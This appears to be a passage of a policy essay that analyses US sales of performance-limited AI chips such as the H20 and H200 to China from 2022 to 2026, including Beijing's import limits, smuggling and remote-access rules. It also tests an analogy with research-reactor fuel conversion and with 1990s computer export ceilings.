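In May 2023 a group of former officials and independent experts asked the department to suspend the project until it had an LEU design. The group included former members of the NRC, among them its former chairman Allison Macfarlane, as Gardner reported for Reuters. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Proposed MCRE Reactor Violates U.S. Nonproliferation Policy of HEU Minimization* (2023) reproduces their letter, which argued that the experiment would undermine a long-standing American policy. An article in Scientific American predicted that other countries would reject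 a double standard and would buy HEU from Russia or build enrichment plants. It also pointed out that the government was paying $90 million of the project's $113 million cost.

The project's backers hope it will lead to a commercial reactor that helps reduce pollution. The HEU would stay at a government laboratory that already handles such material, so the immediate risk of theft is small. The critics' case depends mostly on how other governments would respond, and the evidence on that is mixed. FRM II did not lead many countries to build HEU reactors, and owners who delayed conversion mostly cited money and existing fuel stocks. But the United States leads the conversion program, and a government that wants HEU could cite an American example more effectively than a German one.

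The department went ahead with the experiment. Nuclear News' *INL makes first fuel for Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment* (2025) reports that the laboratory finished the first batch of fuel salt in September 2025 and planned four more by March 2026, out of the 72 to 75 the experiment needs. The Department of Energy's *Idaho National Lab Creates First Batch of Fuel* (2025) says the experiment is expected to run in 2028, while the National Reactor Innovation Center's *Laboratory for Operations and Testing in the United States* (2025) gives 2029 for the reactor's first sustained chain reaction. On either date, a new American reactor would start up on HEU before the government's two largest research reactors are likely to stop using it.

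## How sales of limited chips to China went, 2022 to 2026

In November 2026 Nvidia had American permission to sell hundreds of thousands of H200s to Chinese companies but was shipping none. By then every sale needed an American licence and Chinese import approval. There were always enough buyers, but the US government, the Chinese government and Nvidia each held up sales at some point.

### The H20 and the 15 percent share

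Before April 2025 the US government had little control over how many limited chips went to China, because its rules set no cap on sales of chips below the performance limits. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, by early 2025.

The licence requirement of April 2025 stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. Nvidia then announced a $5.5 billion charge for unsold stock (Gordon 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*). The loss was large because Nvidia had cut the H20's arithmetic speed to meet the export rules for China, and customers elsewhere could buy an H100 instead. An older-generation chip is less risky for the seller because customers in other countries may still want it.

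In July the government reversed itself and said it would license the H20 as part of a trade truce with China. China supplies about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic goods, and had halted exports of them in retaliation for American tariffs. Gordon thinks Chinese pressure probably helped get H20 sales restored. In the same negotiations the United States relaxed its new controls on chip design software and aircraft parts. The H20 had not changed since April, so the reversal is hard to read as a new judgement about how dangerous the chip was.

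In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their sales in China in exchange for licences. The deal covered the H20 and AMD's MI308. On orders of $16 billion, the government's share would have been $2.4 billion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that other industries might follow. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that it made American security principles "negotiable for the right fee".

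The objection seems right about security. A payment to the US Treasury doesn't change what a chip can do in a Chinese data centre, so taking 15 percent of the price didn't make the H20 any safer. If the chip was harmless, the government had no security reason to charge for the licence. The share also gave the government a financial interest in approving more sales.

### Beijing's objections

The Chinese government was wary of the H20's return. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoor" security risks, according to a timeline in Caixin's *U.S. Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026). Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, had suggested that Nvidia's chips could include location tracking to combat smuggling, which gave the regulator a specific concern to raise. Nvidia replied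 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and back doors".

Chinese officials also warned companies doing government-related work against using Nvidia's chips. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster called the H20 neither advanced nor safe, and said consumers could choose not to buy it. Some of this pressure may have been bargaining, but American officials had given Beijing good reason to be wary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television in July that the aim was to sell the Chinese enough that their developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack", and dismissed the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip.

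Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that private companies would buy chips despite guidance from Beijing because they needed them to train and develop their AI. He was right about the demand, but a company's need for chips mattered much less once Beijing moved in 2026 from discouraging purchases to deciding which imports to allow.

### The H200, from permission to delivery

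After a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said in December 2025 that the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The government's share of the sales rose to 25 percent, which it collects as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for required testing on their way to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the conditions in January 2026, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had restarted production of H200s for China.

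Deliveries took much longer. In late February a Commerce Department official, David Peters, told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg, 2026, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*). By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but none had been delivered. In July Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler spoke of "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*), and he has also called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

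In November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used his legal power to publish the licensing records. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that by May 11, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved the sale of 879,868 H200-class chips across 21 applications, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approved total includes AMD's MI325X and counts chips whether or not the companies went on to sell them.

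The approvals covered only about a quarter of the request. But an H200 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as an H20, so the approved chips had at least 4.5 times the total arithmetic performance of the 1.3 million H20s on order a year earlier. The H20s would have had about the same total memory bandwidth as the approved chips, or somewhat more.

China's limits were tighter than America's. In July Chinese officials told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The Information reported that approvals might total fewer than 200,000, and that Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese processors for inference where they could. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

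The first sizeable deliveries to the mainland came in August. *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, although the United States had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. In the House records, the approvals for Tencent and its subsidiaries total 150,000. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest of their H200s outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers would not lose the business.

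Regulators said the companies could send the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system, and use them there. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚* explains that this was not much help because Hong Kong has too few data centres for so many chips and may not have enough power. Purchases for the mainland needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. The newspaper put Nvidia's stock of H200s at about 500,000, most of them reserved for Chinese customers.

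By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The gap between what sellers wanted and what buyers received had become enormous:

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell, by May 2026 | more than 3.4 million |
| US government approved, by May 2026 | 879,868 |
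| Beijing might approve in total, as reported in July | fewer than 200,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November | about 600,000 |
| Delivered to each of several large internet companies | about 10,000 |

(The first two rows include AMD's chips.)

### Nvidia stops shipping

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that "we are no longer shipping" licensed Hopper-generation data-centre products to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on October 25. That would be 60,000 to 96,000 chips if an H200 costs about as much as an H100, which most estimates put at $25,000 to $40,000.

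Those sales can't include most of the Hong Kong stockpile, because Nvidia would then have sold the 600,000 chips for only about $4,000 each. Nvidia can't have sold many of them earlier either, since exports were still trivial in July. Nvidia or its partners probably still owned most of the chips in November, or else the unnamed sources overestimated the number.

Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to stop sending chips when that many were already waiting for Chinese approval, but it was also under intense political pressure in Washington. Huang had resigned a week earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On the day of Kress's announcement, Nvidia created a board committee to oversee national security policy and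 export controls (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

The US government had not withdrawn its permission. Nvidia said it had stopped even though it already held approvals, and Bessent said three days later that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

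The halt appears to cover the H20 as well. The H20 is a Hopper chip, and Nvidia has needed a licence to sell it to China since April 2025, so any H20 it could legally ship there would be among the licensed Hopper products Kress described. The January 2026 rule did little for the H20, because its volume cap allows hardly any shipments of a chip built for China. The 2026 reports of approvals and deliveries are about the H200.

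Chinese buyers still want weaker chips, however. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). These cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export rules. Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards, and it blamed "outdated" curbs (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*).

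### The case for selling

Nvidia and its supporters in government wanted the revenue, but in public they argued mostly for keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's chips. Developers write and tune their software for a particular kind of chip, and switching to another takes time and money. They argued that if Chinese companies kept building on Nvidia's chips, Chinese chipmakers would have fewer customers, less income to spend on better designs and less software that runs on their products. Bessent worried that Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend AI processors, would sell its technology around the world. "We do not want the standard to become Chinese," he said. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

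Limited chips can create dependence only if Chinese developers would choose them over Chinese chips. Gordon wrote in August 2025 that Huawei's chips lagged Nvidia's best but compared favourably with the ones Nvidia could sell in China. If so, the H20 was a weak tool for creating dependence, since a developer who moved to Huawei would give up little except familiar software. The H200 is a much better tool because, according to AsiaOne, it has capabilities that Chinese alternatives have yet to match and is especially useful for training when combined with Nvidia's software.

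The H200's advantage over Huawei's chips is also the capability that critics don't want China to have. A seller can't make the chip more attractive than its Chinese rivals without giving Chinese developers something they can't get at home. Selling it might still be worthwhile if those developers depended on American chips for a long time and the added capability soon became obsolete, but Beijing would have to allow that dependence to develop.

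### The critics' case

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, argued in 2025 that the government should have no incentive to license the sale of the H20 to China, because it was "technology that will enhance its AI capabilities". In *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee also complained that the government had approved H200 sales to companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, and that Nvidia had asked to sell the chips through possible fronts for smugglers.

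The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list, account for 31 percent of the total. The exporter's promise that the chips are not for military purposes is hard to check. Still, being on the list doesn't prove that the army would use the chips, and companies this large have many civilian uses for them.

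The general complaint about capability is stronger, and it applies whoever the buyer is. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H200s. The 879,868 approved chips would make about 430 clusters of that size. Deliveries that are small compared with the number approved can still matter a good deal to the company that gets them. ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 chips, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used, and if the work scaled perfectly, each company could repeat the main part of V3's training in about 11 days.

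### What happened to Chinese chipmakers

The two sides make different predictions about China's own chip industry. If sales of limited chips hold the industry back, it should grow faster when Washington cuts off those sales. If Beijing is determined to replace American chips anyway, the sales should make little difference to the industry's growth.

Cambricon, a Chinese maker of AI chips, has been the most striking success. Caixin reports that its revenue rose roughly 43-fold in the first half of 2025, to 2.88 billion yuan ($413 million), and that it made its first profit. Its share price has risen more than sixfold since September 2024. Four other Chinese designers, Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX, listed their shares in Shanghai or Hong Kong around the end of 2025. Caixin links their growth to the American restrictions, which left customers looking for alternatives.

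That gives the sellers some support, but the timing weakens their case. Nvidia could sell the H20 freely until April 2025, more than halfway through Cambricon's record six months, and investors had begun buying Cambricon's shares well before then. H20 sales evidently did not prevent a domestic industry from growing quickly, although they may have slowed it.

Cambricon was also growing from a tiny base. Its revenue for those six months was about a sixth of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in a single quarter of 2026, when Beijing was blocking most of the chips. (Huawei is the more important competitor, and Cambricon's figures say nothing about it.)

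Prices and orders suggest that Chinese buyers did not think homemade chips were as good as Nvidia's. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers also ordered three million weaker cards from Nvidia. James (2026) wrote in August 2026, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that homemade chips had cornered the Chinese market and that the H200 had arrived too late. But market share is poor evidence of what Chinese companies would prefer, because Beijing was deciding how many H200s they could have.

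The most plausible reading is that Chinese chips had become good enough for much of the inference market but not for the most demanding training. This closely fits Beijing's instructions, which let in some H200s for work that Chinese chips did badly and kept the rest of the market for Chinese manufacturers. That is close to the worst outcome for the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent, since China gets help where it is weakest while its chipmakers keep the customers they need to improve.

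Nobody has really tested whether large, steady sales would make China dependent, because Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and Beijing never let the H200 in on a large scale. The record does show that the seller's government can't create dependence by itself. The Chinese government understood the American plan, partly because American officials had explained it on television, and it had the power to refuse.

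### Smuggling and rented computing

A performance limit on exports matters less if buyers can get stronger chips in other ways, such as smuggling. A company in a third country buys restricted chips, declaring that they will stay there, and somebody then moves them to China. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Singapore has investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have been sent on from there. Malaysia is also looking into whether chips left its territory.

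Smuggled chips are expensive. In October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, over three times the already inflated price of an H200 server. These prices suggest that the controls keep supply scarce, but they also show that a company with enough money can find a seller.

Renting chips was simpler and often legal. A data centre in Malaysia could buy advanced chips and rent them to a Chinese company, whose engineers would use them over the internet. American export law mostly controlled where the hardware went, and these chips never entered China. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told colleagues that this let China "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed his bill to extend the controls to remote access, and senators proposed other measures, including government tracking of exported chips.

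In May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance on a similar possible loophole, which may have let Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China obtain Blackwell chips. At a hearing in July, Representative Bill Huizenga asked why the guidance let Chinese companies keep chips they had acquired through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a licence for the chips should report the violation themselves.

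Together these routes meant that the export limit no longer determined the best chip a Chinese developer could use. A Chinese company that could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia did not have to train on H20s, and traces of Blackwell hardware in recent Chinese models suggest that some companies used Blackwells instead. The limit still left developers with burdens such as rent and the risk of losing access.

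### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The US government acted to restrict rented computing on November 16, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau to issue it. This was unusual because the Bureau is part of the Commerce Department. Bessent had publicly complained that Commerce was slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid upsetting relations with China.

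According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the rule now requires a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million.

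The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. DeepSeek's V3 cluster had a combined score of about 32 million, so a data centre renting out a similar cluster would be well over the threshold. An operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a large cluster among several buildings, because the threshold applies to the total across data centres that share work over a network. Smaller, separate clusters could still serve finished models or generate text for reinforcement learning, since neither task needs thousands of closely connected chips, so the rule is likely to restrict large training runs more than inference.

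Under the rule, a data centre also needs a licence if it buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold, even if it was not the original buyer. Centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days from November 19, when the rule took effect, to get a licence. After that, they may face restrictions on future supplies. Morrison Foerster considers some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of existing arrangements contestable, so older contracts may lead to disputes.

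To make smuggling harder, the rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau considers more likely than most countries to be used for diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption. The rule's effectiveness still depends heavily on what an exporter knows about its customer's customers, and a company that hides who is renting its chips will be as hard to catch as one that hides where it is sending them.

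Beijing has told Chinese developers to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, and Washington now requires a licence before a data centre abroad can run a large number of advanced chips for them. Hong Kong doesn't solve this problem, because American export rules treat it as part of China and it has little room for the chips already there. Bessent cited the new limits on remote access when he said that sales of older chips needed no further restriction. If the licence requirement works, the performance limit on those chips will matter more than it did when developers could rent stronger ones.

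## Does the reactor precedent apply to chips?

Someone could defend selling limited chips by comparing them to converted research reactors. Conversion made the reactors less dangerous, and scientists could still use their neutrons for research. By this reasoning, selling limited chips is sound policy because they withhold a dangerous capability while letting Chinese companies keep their AI services.

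Nobody seems to have published this argument, so the version tested here is a reconstruction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, such as the Manhattan Project, arms control treaties and the IAEA, but does not discuss reactor conversion. The nearest published comparison supports denying access to chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Hatz also describes "Chips for Peace", a proposal modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. It would share the benefits of AI widely but restrict hardware for countries that don't join.

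The argument needs six premises, and reactor conversion itself satisfied some of them only partly.

### The limit makes the dangerous use impractical

The enrichment limit works much better against terrorists than against a state with an enrichment plant, which it mostly just delays. The chip controls target a large state and its richest companies, which is the harder case.

Buyers can also make up for weak chips by buying more of them. If the 1.3 million H20s on order in early 2025 had run as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s and the work had divided perfectly, they could have repeated DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in about 14 hours. Work never divides that well, but even at a hundredth of that speed, pretraining would have taken about two months.

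*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests a deeper problem. It compares training a model to enriching uranium, which makes a chip similar to a centrifuge, the machine that does the enriching. (It calls the analogy imperfect.) On this view, the reactor precedent compares chips with the wrong thing, because fuel is the material and a chip is the machine. Nonproliferation specialists judge enrichment plants by breakout time, the shortest time in which a state could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon. Roughly:

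breakout time = work needed / (number of machines × output of each)

A performance ceiling limits only the output of each machine, so a buyer can compensate by buying more machines unless the seller also limits how many it sells.

A defender could reply that if the US government mainly wants to stay ahead, it only has to make training slow and expensive for China, not impossible. This is a fair defence of the H20, at least for pretraining, but not of the H200, which is as fast at arithmetic as the H100. The argument also weakens the comparison with reactors, since nobody presented conversion to the public as a way to make bombs somewhat more expensive.

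### The permitted use survives

Limited chips satisfy this premise better than the others. An H20 serves a single user as fast as an H100, and an H200 can still do everything it could when it was new.

But the permitted use of chips now overlaps with the dangerous one. A neutron beam doesn't help anyone build a bomb, whereas a data centre that answers customers' questions by day can generate training data at night. The Institute for Progress made this objection about the H20. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues more generally that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is so different from nuclear technology that policy based on the comparison is conceptually flawed.

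Civilian reactors weren't completely harmless either, because LEU fuel produces some plutonium. But physicists can calculate how much, and inspectors can check the spent fuel. A chip customer decides how much of the text generated on the chips goes into building the next model, and the seller has no reliable way to find out. The premise is therefore true of chips, but it supports the argument less strongly than it does for reactors.

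### The supplier accepts the limit at home

The United States applied the conversion policy to itself. The NNSA converts American reactors as well as foreign ones, though the country has been slow to finish and keeps HEU for its navy. Chip policy puts no equivalent limit on American companies, which can buy B200s, and the January 2026 rule is meant to keep China's computing behind theirs.

The reactor record suggests this may not matter much, because owners who delayed conversion mostly cited money and existing fuel stocks. But the owner of a Dutch test reactor was not competing with the United States for geopolitical power. A better comparison may be the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American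 dominance, and that rivals won't regard any proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

Unequal agreements can last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, while its other members agree not to acquire them. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. The United States and China don't yet have such a shared interest in AI.

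### The recipient shares the purpose

Most reactor owners had no use for a bomb. China even helped make low-enriched uranium cores for the small reactors it had built abroad, so Beijing objects to capability-limited chips because they lack the capability it wants, not because it opposes such limits on principle.

When Washington agreed to license the H20 again, Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* pointed out that the plan to keep China dependent on American technology did not fit Beijing's drive for self-reliance. The history of export controls makes the plan look worse. Galeev and Sastry report in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that ChinCom tends to come up in Chinese policy discussions. ChinCom was the system of controls imposed on China after it entered the Korean War, and it was harsher than the one for the Soviet bloc.

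A defender could reply that recipients never had to share American motives, since Chile and Libya converted their reactors for their own reasons. Chinese companies want chips badly enough to order three million weaker graphics cards, and the defender could argue that this demand is sufficient for a bargain.

Reactor conversion required the recipient to accept the new fuel and then keep to the limit. A reactor operator had no reason to enrich the fuel afterwards. But an AI company short of computing power has a strong reason to get around a limit on its chips, so the seller has to do all the enforcement.

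### No rival sells the unrestricted product

The United States had the least leverage over reactor owners where Russia would sell them HEU, as it did for FRM II. Huawei is the comparable alternative supplier in the chip market, though buyers can also turn to smugglers and foreign data centres.

In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute describe how Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, makes advanced chips on older circuit-printing machines by exposing the most critical layers two to four times. SMIC's newest process costs an estimated 40 to 50 percent more than the Taiwanese equivalent, and as few as 20 percent of the chips may work. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI accelerators in 2025, most of them made from a stockpile of Taiwanese silicon, and it aimed to produce 1.6 million of the main processor dies in 2026. Even so, Fedasiuk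 and Torres put China's capacity at only 1 to 2 percent of the American-led industry's.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei can't catch up. The computing power used for a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a supplier needs good chips in enormous numbers.

The premise is therefore roughly true for now, which weakens the sellers' argument that Huawei will take the market if Nvidia leaves it. If Huawei can't supply enough chips, a ban leaves Chinese developers short and sales relieve the shortage. A ceiling on American chips sends customers to Huawei if it can supply them. The sellers' best answer is that Huawei is weak today and would use the extra revenue from a ban to improve. That is coherent, but Beijing has been reserving much of the market for Chinese manufacturers regardless of what Washington allows.

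American law has a similar test. Officials who control an emerging technology must consider its development abroad, the effect of the controls on American development, and how well the controls would limit its spread (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). Cremean concludes that controls on AI hardware might have marginal short-term benefits but may be counterproductive overall. If that is right, it is an argument against restricting chips at all rather than for a performance ceiling in particular.

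### The limit keeps its meaning as technology advances

Experts disagree about where to set the enrichment limit for uranium, but the critical mass at 20 percent enrichment has not changed since 1954. A ceiling on chip capability, however, goes out of date and can become either too strict or too loose.

A fixed limit on chip performance gets stricter relative to the best systems as chips improve and training runs grow, but looser relative to any particular dangerous ability, because developers learn to achieve the same results with less computing power, as DeepSeek did with V3. A chip that was too weak to reach a dangerous level of ability affordably one year may be good enough the next.

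The usual reply is that officials can move the ceiling. Rhodium Group calls this a "sliding scale", as opposed to a fixed limit. Suppose permitted chips improve as fast as the best ones, doubling in speed every 1.43 years, or about 1.6-fold a year. If training runs grow 4.2-fold a year and take the same time as before, a developer that wants to keep up needs about 2.6 times as many chips each year. The number of chips sold would then matter more and more relative to the performance ceiling.

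### Replacing fuel and adding chips

Even if all six premises held, a chip sale would affect the total danger differently from a reactor conversion. Conversion replaced HEU with a less dangerous fuel, whereas a data centre that buys H200s ends up with more computing power than before.

A chip sale is more like the original exports of reactor fuel than the later conversions. Those exports began with a 20 percent enrichment limit but expanded to HEU three years later to improve performance. The move from the H20 to the H200 is uncomfortably similar, although chips at least become obsolete.

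Sales could still replace stronger chips that the buyer would otherwise use. Some Chinese developers seem to have used Blackwell chips, so an H200 might replace a smuggled or rented Blackwell. But the sale doesn't make the buyer give up the stronger chip, and a company short of computing power would presumably use both.

The interim fuel that the National Academies proposed in 2016 is a closer match for limited chips than full conversion is, because both are half-measures. The fuel would have been safer than weapon-grade fuel but still highly enriched. The case for it was strong because the reactors were certain to keep burning weapon-grade uranium otherwise, and because the plan ended with low-enriched uranium. Few chip buyers are certain to use more capable chips if they can't get limited ones, and the chip rules have no planned end point.

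### The computer export ceilings of the 1990s

The United States has already tried selling computers below a performance ceiling. In the 1990s it rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, and required a licence above a certain score. Officials worried mainly about nuclear weapons design, code-breaking and military command systems. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace how the ceiling rose. From 1996 it depended on the buyer's country, and China and Russia were in the third of four tiers. For civilian buyers in China, the successive ceilings were:

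| Set or announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The ceiling doubled about every 15 months from 1996 to 2002. By 2004 a new desktop computer scored between 6,000 and 12,000, so many home computers would have exceeded the 1996 ceiling.

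Officials mostly based the ceiling on computers about to go on sale. The August 2000 figure of 28,000 was slightly above the score of an eight-processor machine they expected to be common within months. The 2002 figure matched a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticized the justification for that increase, which focused on the availability of such computers.

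There was a reasonable case for following the market, since a government can't control a product that is widely sold. But foreign competition doesn't explain the earlier increases. GAO's 1998 testimony *Export Controls* found that countries in China's tier could not get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, and that American manufacturers reported losing no sales there to foreign rivals.

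No one tied the ceilings to a particular danger, either. Engineers designed the F-22, then America's most advanced fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. The law required the President to report on all military uses of computers up to each new ceiling. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the August 2000 report covered 22 uses, although a government-sponsored study had listed 172. The study could not determine which countries were able to use the machines for which purposes, because American intelligence agencies had not collected that information systematically.

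GAO's main criticism was that buyers could link many uncontrolled computers together. Engineers had built such clusters from ordinary parts, with scores of up to about 70,000, two and a half times the ceiling. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos added that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand, but this didn't stop anyone for long.

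MTOPS was also a poor measure because it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the machine fetched data from memory or moved it between processors. Its defenders argued that an imperfect measure was better than none. In 2006 the government replaced it with a measure based on 64-bit arithmetic, which gave specialized "vector" processors three times the weight of ordinary ones. According to the Federal Register, the government considered the clusters China had already built from commercial parts when it set the new ceiling. It had stopped trying to restrict ordinary machines and kept its controls for the most specialized ones.

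Promises about use were no easier to enforce. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules and installed them at a nuclear weapons laboratory. After two years of negotiation, it moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. A Sun Microsystems machine turned up at a Chinese military research institute in 1997, and China sent it back. China agreed to inspections after delivery in 1998, but four years later the United States still had a backlog of about 700 visits, some of them for machines that no longer needed a licence.

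The ceilings are a better precedent for limited chips than reactor conversion is, but they are a discouraging one. Some conditions have improved since the 1990s. Clusters then used parts that anyone could buy, whereas a few companies now make nearly all the best accelerators. The chip rules also restrict small but dense chips, and the remote-access rule counts the total computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese companies.

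In other ways conditions are worse for export controls today. During the Cold War the United States had CoCom, a committee of allied governments that coordinated controls on the Soviet bloc until 1994. Galeev and Sastry judge that it broadly worked, partly because Soviet ministries wasted what they smuggled by bidding against one another for the same machines. But it leaked badly even with allied support, and they expect less of today's controls because alliances are weaker and the target is much more capable.

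In the same period, Sandia National Laboratory suggested allowing a computer to be exported only after its maker had sold a minimum number in the United States, perhaps 100 or 500. The January 2026 chip rule similarly requires that a chip be available in the United States and ties export volume to US sales. A US official told GAO that Sandia's idea was flawed because it was not based on national security interests. The same criticism applies to the current rule, because how well a chip sells in the United States has little to do with whether it is safe to export.

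### What a chip policy modelled on conversion would require

A policy that followed the reactor example would need a chip that runs finished models well but can't take part in a large training run. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for technical solutions to stop chips from being used with "large numbers of other such items" to train models with dangerous capabilities, as quoted in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024).

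Scher and Thiergart propose fixed sets of 128 chips with only a slow link to the outside. A rough calculation suggests that such a link could let the chips run models while greatly slowing training across sets. At the rates LMSYS measured, 128 H100s would need less than 4 megabytes a second to receive prompts and send answers as text, so a link of 10 megabytes a second would be ample. Training a 70-billion-parameter model across several sets would mean exchanging about 140 gigabytes of adjustments to the model's weights at each step. Each exchange would take nearly four hours over the same link, and 10,000 of them would take more than four years. A developer could instead train inside a single set, but DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would take nearly two and a half years on 128 H800s.

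Unlike the H20's design, the slow link would also hinder reinforcement learning, because the chips that generate attempts need updated copies of the model as it improves. Sending a full copy of DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits per parameter would take about 19 hours.

The limit would also inconvenience ordinary customers. Loading a new model with 1.6 trillion parameters would take almost two days, and services that handle video would need a faster link. An operator could bring the model in on a disk, but somebody would have to control the disks, because a developer could also use them to carry training adjustments. Better methods of distributed training, which exchange adjustments less often or compress them, could weaken the limit further. A developer might also divide a run among several providers to stay under a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting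 bank transfers to avoid reporting rules.

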